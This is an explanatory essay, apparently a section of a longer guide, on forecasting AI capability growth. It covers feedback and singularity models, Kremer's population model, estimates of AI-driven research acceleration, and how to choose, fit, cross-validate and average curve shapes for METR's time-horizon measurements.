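Rising growth rates are weak evidence for a singularity. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, and the pattern continued, its growth would be superexponential but it would never reach infinity. Measurements over a limited period also can't show that research cycles will keep getting shorter. A minimum cycle length would prevent a singularity but provide little reassurance about safety, since research that ran ten times as fast as today's would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

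### How limits produce an S-curve

A ceiling changes accelerating growth in much the same way as it changes an exponential. Multiplying the feedback equation by the unused share of a ceiling L gives

dA/dt = kA^r (1 − A/L)

As with the logistic, growth stops near L, whatever the value of r, but this S-curve is steeper in the middle.

The growth rate now rises until the technology reaches a fraction (r − 1)/r of its ceiling, then falls. For r = 1.2 this peak comes at one-sixth of the ceiling, when fewer than three doublings remain, and for r = 2 it comes at half the ceiling, when one doubling remains. Doubling times keep shrinking almost until the peak, so accelerating progress doesn't mean the ceiling is far away.

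The ceiling's height also affects the timing less than it does for a logistic. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, growth without a ceiling reaches 1,000 times the starting level in 5.8 years and a million times in 7.2 years. Raising the estimated ceiling a thousandfold would therefore delay the date when growth reaches it by only a year or two.

Genewein and colleagues expect some kind of friction to produce such an S-shape well before any singularity, but they say nobody knows where it will set in for AI research. Ord lists several candidates, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. He suggests growth could pass through four phases: today's exponential at human speed, an acceleration as AI takes over the research, a faster exponential once the cycles reach their minimum length, and a plateau.

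### Kremer's population model

Human population provides the longest record of this kind of feedback. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled a world in which more people produce more ideas and better technology feeds more people. In his model, which Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, summarizes, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Living standards stay at subsistence, because population rises to absorb every gain in output. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself:

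dP/dt = bP²

This is the feedback equation with r = 2. It fits the broad pattern well, since for most of history larger populations did grow faster. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order, as the model predicts. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on a single trend over time, though the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

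In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion. Population fell below the curve after about 1970 because families had fewer children as they became richer. Better technology no longer produced more people at an increasing rate, so the second of the four premises failed. This need not happen with AI, because companies can run as many copies of an AI system as their chips allow.

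Critics also question whether the earlier growth was hyperbolic. Most population figures from before 1500 are rough guesses, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that they are too unreliable to distinguish steady acceleration from a few sudden jumps. The economist Robin Hanson fitted three exponential periods to two million years of world economic output. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. According to Sandberg, a hyperbola fitted the data worse.

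A hyperbola implies that the growth rate should already be rising, while Hanson's periods imply a constant growth rate until something as important as farming or industry comes along. There are only two transitions between his periods, which is little evidence for predicting when the next might happen.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, a researcher at METR, and his colleagues estimate whether AI research has already passed the threshold. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

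- the returns to research, λ/β
- the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability
- the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. If λ/β is 1, then 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. In that case, a one-point improvement in AI has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next point.

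Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's effect on researchers' productivity was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has since risen 4-fold, as Anthropic's staff reported, that is a gain of about 9% per point, and the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

The 4-fold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was 2-fold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain per point is only about 4%. Research output also rises by a smaller percentage than engineers' speed does, because research needs computing power too.

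On the other hand, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the recent points may have raised productivity by more. If the first eight raised it by only 20%, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold to reach the 4-fold total. That is 15% per point, which is at the threshold. The result also depends on λ/β. If algorithms are improving 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a 4-fold gain in productivity would be enough.

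The finding that AI isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore plausible but fragile. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%.

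Feedback below the threshold can still make growth much faster. At the strength implied by the 4-fold figure, every 1% of progress that comes from outside inputs leads to another 0.56%, which leads to 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. As long as the outside inputs keep growing, the long-run growth rate would be more than double the rate without feedback. But feedback alone would not keep raising the growth rate, which would fall towards zero if the outside inputs stopped growing.

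### One ratio in the AI Futures Model

A forecaster can directly assume how fast the doubling times shrink instead of estimating λ and β. The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues use to forecast AI progress, has a parameter for the ratio of successive doubling times of the time horizon. A ratio of 0.92 means each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 1.12. Raising the ratio from 0.92 to 1 moves a forecast from 2034 to after 2045.

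The table shows why the forecast is so sensitive. It assumes a first doubling of four months and leaves out the rest of the model.

| Doublings needed | Months at a ratio of 1 | Months at a ratio of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 17 |
| 10 | 40 | 28 |
| 20 | 80 | 41 |
| 30 | 120 | 46 |

The choice of ratio hardly matters for a milestone five doublings away, but for one 30 doublings away, the lower ratio shortens the wait from ten years to less than four. A forecaster who is unsure what time horizon the milestone requires will also get a much narrower range of dates with the lower ratio, because the last ten of those 30 doublings take only five months.

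The data needed to estimate the ratio accumulate slowly. Suppose a forecaster measures each doubling time with an independent error of 20%. After five doublings, a true ratio of 0.92 differs from 1 by only about 1.3 standard errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten doublings, the difference is almost four standard errors.

Even a precise estimate can be misleading if the doubling times didn't shrink steadily. Three doublings of seven months followed by two of four months give a fitted ratio of about 0.85, although the rate changed only once. Extrapolating that ratio gives ever shorter doublings and a singularity within about two years. If the change was a single jump, the next two doublings will take four months each.

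## Choosing among curve shapes: the case of AI time horizons

Forecasters have fitted exponentials, S-curves and accelerating curves to METR's time horizons. All of them match past measurements fairly well, but their predictions for when an AI system will first reach a one-month horizon range from late 2027 to never. Some of the forecasts can now be compared with later measurements.

### METR's reasons for an exponential

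For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and found that the exponential fitted much better than either. Its researchers also considered a double exponential,

ln h = a + be^(ct)

where h is the horizon and t is the release date. When c is close to zero this is almost an ordinary exponential, so the double exponential can always fit at least as well. But METR had only 12 frontier models, and the plain exponential already followed them closely with two parameters. The researchers expected a third parameter to fit noise.

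METR rejected the logistic curve because time horizons had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown to fit, small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. Any fitted ceiling would therefore be unreliable, but that isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. A logistic curve with its ceiling at a ten-year time horizon would have fitted the 2025 data about as well as the exponential did.

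METR doesn't expect the exponential to last forever either. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, it accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential. An AI system that could do everything human experts can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. METR has little data on how sharply growth would speed up.

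### Two S-curve forecasts from one paper

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The paper contains two forecasts, which are easy to confuse because their key dates are exactly a year apart.

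The simpler forecast fits a single logistic to the horizon itself. The inflection point is 6 June 2025, so the curve implies that growth was already slowing when the paper came out. METR estimated a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the inflection point. The curve was somewhat lower than that in June, when it reached half its ceiling, so the ceiling is roughly four hours.

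The other forecast multiplies a logistic curve for the base model by a reasoning factor that contains a second logistic. The base component has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. This model gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off after that.

Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error. They don't give a unit, but the size of the values implies squared minutes, so the square root in the last column is a typical error in minutes.

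| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | squared error in the horizon | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, logistic | likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, flexible splines | likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, exponential | likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

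The single logistic has the smallest error, but it is also the only curve fitted by minimizing the error the table reports. The two-component exponential in the last row becomes METR's exponential when its reasoning term is set to zero, so it could not do worse than METR's exponential if both were fitted the same way. Yet its error is more than eight times as large. The errors in the table therefore depend on the fitting procedure as well as the shape, and can't be used to rank the shapes.

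Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also note that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They don't claim to have refuted continued exponential growth, but a later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a much bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They still disclaim any rigorous forecast in its abstract, and they add a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

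### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Fitting a curve requires a loss function, which sets how much each error counts. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4, which has a time horizon of 4 minutes, and GPT-5, which has one of 137 minutes. The errors are 0.8 and 27.4 minutes. If the loss function squares them, they become 0.64 and 751, so GPT-5's error counts almost 1,200 times as much as GPT-4's. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, they are equal.

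When errors are measured in minutes, the oldest models barely affect the fit. GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds. If a curve put it at one minute, 30 times too long, the penalty would be smaller than for missing GPT-5's horizon by 1%.

The single logistic is therefore mostly a fit to the models of 2024 and 2025. Ge and colleagues describe progress since o1-preview (September 2024) as a steep linear rise, and the middle of a logistic looks like a steady gain in minutes. The objection doesn't apply to the two-component model, which they fitted to the success or failure of each attempt.

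The loss function should match the likely measurement errors. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, for both short and long horizons. If a factor-of-two error is about equally likely for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the loss function should count it equally for both, which favours measuring error in logarithms. Squared error in minutes would be right if METR mismeasured every model by a similar number of minutes, which is impossible for a model with a two-second horizon.

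An ordinary regression on logarithms isn't ideal either, because it gives the newest models the same weight as the rest even though their error bars are wider. METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was 11 times the lower end, instead of the usual 4 times. If measurement were the only source of error, that point should get about a third of the usual weight.

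Choosing a loss function partly means choosing an axis. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* describes the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the exponential in time horizons as essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, but squared errors on those two axes would give the models very different weights.

### How the forecasts fared

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the single logistic's ceiling of about four hours. The interval around that estimate was too wide to show that the ceiling was wrong. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it later estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes.

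These numbers come from two different task suites. Ge and colleagues fitted curves to horizons measured on METR's original tasks, while the estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on the new suite. Raising the logistic's ceiling by 55% gives about six hours, half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

That estimate also depends on METR's statistical choices. METR found that Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, which makes the standard success curve too shallow. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Roughly correcting for errors in the task lengths and dropping the public tasks gave a horizon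 of about 5 hours with several of the curves.

The Opus 4.6 result alone was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against a six-hour ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours or more makes that ceiling very hard to defend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted levelling off too soon, which is a fair criticism of the single logistic.

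The same measurements don't favour either the two-component model or METR's long-run exponential, because both were probably too low by about the same amount. At a doubling time of about seven months, a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 grows to about 7 hours by early July 2026, or about 11 hours on the new tasks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had passed that level by April.

The two forecasts diverge only after July 2026, when the reasoning component is at about half its ceiling. If the base component has nearly stopped growing, the total can then at most double. METR's exponential would quadruple by about August 2027, to more than 40 hours on the new tasks. But METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the suite could still show that a new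 model is much more capable than today's, but not precisely enough for extrapolation. METR can refute a six-hour ceiling with its present tasks, but it needs longer ones to test the two-component model.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits a wider set of curve shapes to the newer data. Moss uses item response theory, which test designers use to score exams when different students answer different questions. Each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Moss models difficulty as rising with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

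Ability then follows one of four curves over time. If ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. The fitted quadratic and power-law curves for ability both accelerate. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month.

| Curve for ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
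| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | – |

Moss scored each of the four fits by how well it predicts an observation left out of the fitting. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. A METR researcher objected that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit data going back to 2019. After Moss added the older AI models, the scores differed by at most about 3 points.

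Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The data hardly changed the prior range for the singularity date, so a forecaster who expected a singularity around 2035 before seeing the data would still expect it then.

The intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats the human completion times as exact. On its page about statistical choices, METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of 4. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have human completion times, according to a statistician who works with METR.

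The required success rate also affects the dates. Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of success on half the tasks of a certain length and a 45% chance on the other half. Its chance is 80% on a task midway between the two groups in difficulty, but 70% on a task drawn at random. For 80% success on random tasks, Moss's three unbounded curves reach a time horizon of one month 14 to 25 months later than in the table. Even the shortest of these delays is longer than the ten months between the fastest and slowest of the three curves at 50% success.

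Its size is uncertain, though. For one recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gives an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes on random tasks, while METR's gives 42 minutes. The METR statistician's Bayesian model gave recent systems horizons about twice as long as METR's.

### Equal multiples and equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of task length, which is always the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart, also adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. They analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead.

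Their curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one. The tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A flat region can distort a trend. Suppose that each added unit of ability normally lets AI systems handle tasks ten times as long, and that they gain one unit a year. Going from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks would normally take about 14 months. If the flat region reduces that step to 0.3 units, it takes less than four months. A forecaster who saw only the horizons would think that progress had sped up and then slowed down, although ability rose steadily throughout.

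To check their conversion, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, predicted each group from a fit to the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both versions of their method beat a straight-line baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these systems, the new horizon lies outside METR's 95% interval.

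This casts more doubt on how to interpret METR's chart than on its trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. With its straight-line assumption, METR seems to measure ability well but convert it into minutes somewhat inaccurately. Since the ability estimates follow the same path as METR's horizons, the faster progress since 2024 isn't an artifact of the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly say that they don't dispute the exponential growth.

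Their result matters more for long forecasts, because nobody knows whether the conversion stays straight beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons could rise sharply even if the pace of AI research stayed the same. If they are much more difficult, horizons could appear to reach a ceiling while ability kept rising. Forecasters can't predict either outcome from a curve fitted to horizons under 16 hours.

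### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

Cross-validation means fitting a curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. It guards against curves that follow noise, because noise in the first part doesn't help to predict the rest.

METR's page on its statistical choices describes such a test for the curve that relates success to task length. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each AI system. Using one shared slope predicted the left-out tasks best of all the alternatives METR tried, which suggests that the separate slopes were mostly fitting noise.

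The result of a cross-validation depends on which data the forecaster leaves out. If only one task attempt by GPT-5 is left out, GPT-5's other attempts and those of similar models already show roughly how that attempt will turn out. All four of Moss's curves give GPT-5 nearly the same ability, so they all predict the attempt well. This kind of test can show whether a curve fits the period covered by the data, but hardly anything about what comes afterwards.

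Hindcasts are a form of cross-validation that leaves out all data after a certain date. Epoch AI ran them on METR's time horizons. It fitted eight curves to the AI models released up to January 2024, scored each curve's forecasts for the following months, then added the next AI model and repeated the process. It decided in advance that its main test would be forecasts six months ahead. To check how robust the ranking was, it dropped individual AI models and looked at whether a different curve ranked first.

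These hindcasts provide almost no evidence about a plateau. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, and Epoch restricted the quadratic and several other curves so that they could not slow down. The best-performing curve, which used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, also relies on a distinction few forecasters would have drawn in early 2024.

Six months is also too short to distinguish many curve shapes. At a doubling time of four months, six months covers only one and a half doublings, and even a logistic and a hyperbola can look much alike over three doublings. A forecaster predicting 2030 should score hindcasts made several years ahead if the record allows it, but METR's record begins in 2019, so it contains very few independent periods of that length.

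### Penalties and priors

Scores such as BIC penalize a curve for each extra parameter, but they don't correct for a badly chosen loss function. If we take the errors in Ge and colleagues' table at face value, with 15 AI models as data points, the single logistic's BIC is about 35 points lower than that of METR's exponential, even after a penalty of less than 3 points for its extra parameter. A gap of 35 would normally mean that the data are about 40 million times as likely under the logistic as under the exponential.

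Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR published an estimate far above that curve's ceiling. The calculation is flawed because it assumes that errors are the same size in minutes for every model, and because only the logistic was fitted to minimize them. If both curves had been fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, the comparison would have been much closer.

When several shapes fit the data about equally well, forecasters have to weight them mostly using other information. Ge and colleagues likewise leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive.

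What is known about the causes of progress can favor any of the shapes. If computing power and research staff will keep growing for several years, an exponential is a reasonable choice for that period. Evidence that AI systems already speed up AI research makes accelerating curves more likely, and a known shortage of training data, chips or money within the forecast period makes levelling off more likely.

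### Averaging over shapes

A forecaster who can't choose between shapes can assign each a probability and average the results. Suppose that we give Moss's straight line a weight of 40% and the power law, the quadratic and the saturating curve 20% each. The straight line gives a chance of about 84% that the 50% horizon will reach one month by the end of 2028, treating its interval as a normal distribution. The two accelerating curves give about 99% and nearly 100%, and the saturating curve about zero. The combined chance is

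0.4 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.73

The table repeats the calculation for other dates and for different weights on saturation, keeping the weights on the other three curves in the same proportions.

| Weight on saturation | By end of 2027 | By mid-2028 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 54% | 87% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% | 46% | 73% | 80% | 20% |
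| 50% | 14% | 29% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

In this average, the chance of never reaching a one-month time horizon is almost exactly the weight on the saturating curve, because the other three curves all reach it. METR's data barely affect this number, since all four curves fit them about equally well. Someone who reports a 20% chance of "never" is reporting a judgment about saturation and should give the reasons for it.

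The curves' forecasts have to be combined by averaging probabilities rather than dates, because September 2028 can't be averaged with never. Dropping the saturating curve to get an average date would raise the other curves' combined weight to 100%. The combined forecast still has a median date if the probability of ever reaching the threshold is above 50%. With a 20% weight on saturation, the median date is around the end of July 2028.

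An average of several curves doesn't account for shapes left out of it. Moss, for example, left out a line with a break in it. Another possible shape is a saturating curve followed by a new wave of progress, which would reach a one-month time horizon after a delay. Giving a small weight to "none of these", spread over a wide range of dates, is a crude but sensible way to allow for such cases.

### A procedure for choosing

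The order of these steps matters, because each one limits the choices that come after it.

1. Choose the measure. State the unit, the required success rate and the set of tasks, and don't join results from different task suites without adjusting them. A forecast about replacing workers on jobs where mistakes are costly needs a high success rate, even though the 50% horizon is easier to measure.

2. Choose the window. Start it at a change with a known cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and fit a longer window as well. If the two give very different rates and hindcasts don't favour either, carry both forward with weights.

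3. Choose the shapes. Include at least one curve with a constant growth rate, one that speeds up and one that levels off. Fit them all with the same loss function, on a scale where measurement errors have similar sizes, and hindcast them over the distance you need to forecast.

4. Set the ceiling. Look for a physical, economic or input limit before fitting one. If no source gives a convincing value, work out the lowest ceiling at which the milestone is still possible and estimate the probability that the true ceiling is below it.

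5. Set the feedback. Estimate how much the technology adds to its own research and whether other inputs hold that research back. Where the evidence is weak, run the forecast once with constant doubling times and once with each doubling slightly shorter than the last, and weight the two.

6. Add the error. Include mistakes in the latest measurements, uncertainty in the rate and future shocks. If the latest horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, or about four months at the current rate.

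7. Write down which result would change the weights, and by how much, before it arrives.

For the last step, suppose a forecaster puts a 20% weight on curves that level off. Those curves imply a 5% chance that METR measures a horizon above 60 hours by the end of 2027, and the other curves imply a 70% chance. If METR has tasks long enough to measure such a horizon and finds one, the weight on levelling off falls to 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 2%. If METR tests the leading models on such tasks and finds no horizon above 60 hours, the weight rises to 44%. If METR still has no tasks of that length, the weight should stay at 20%.
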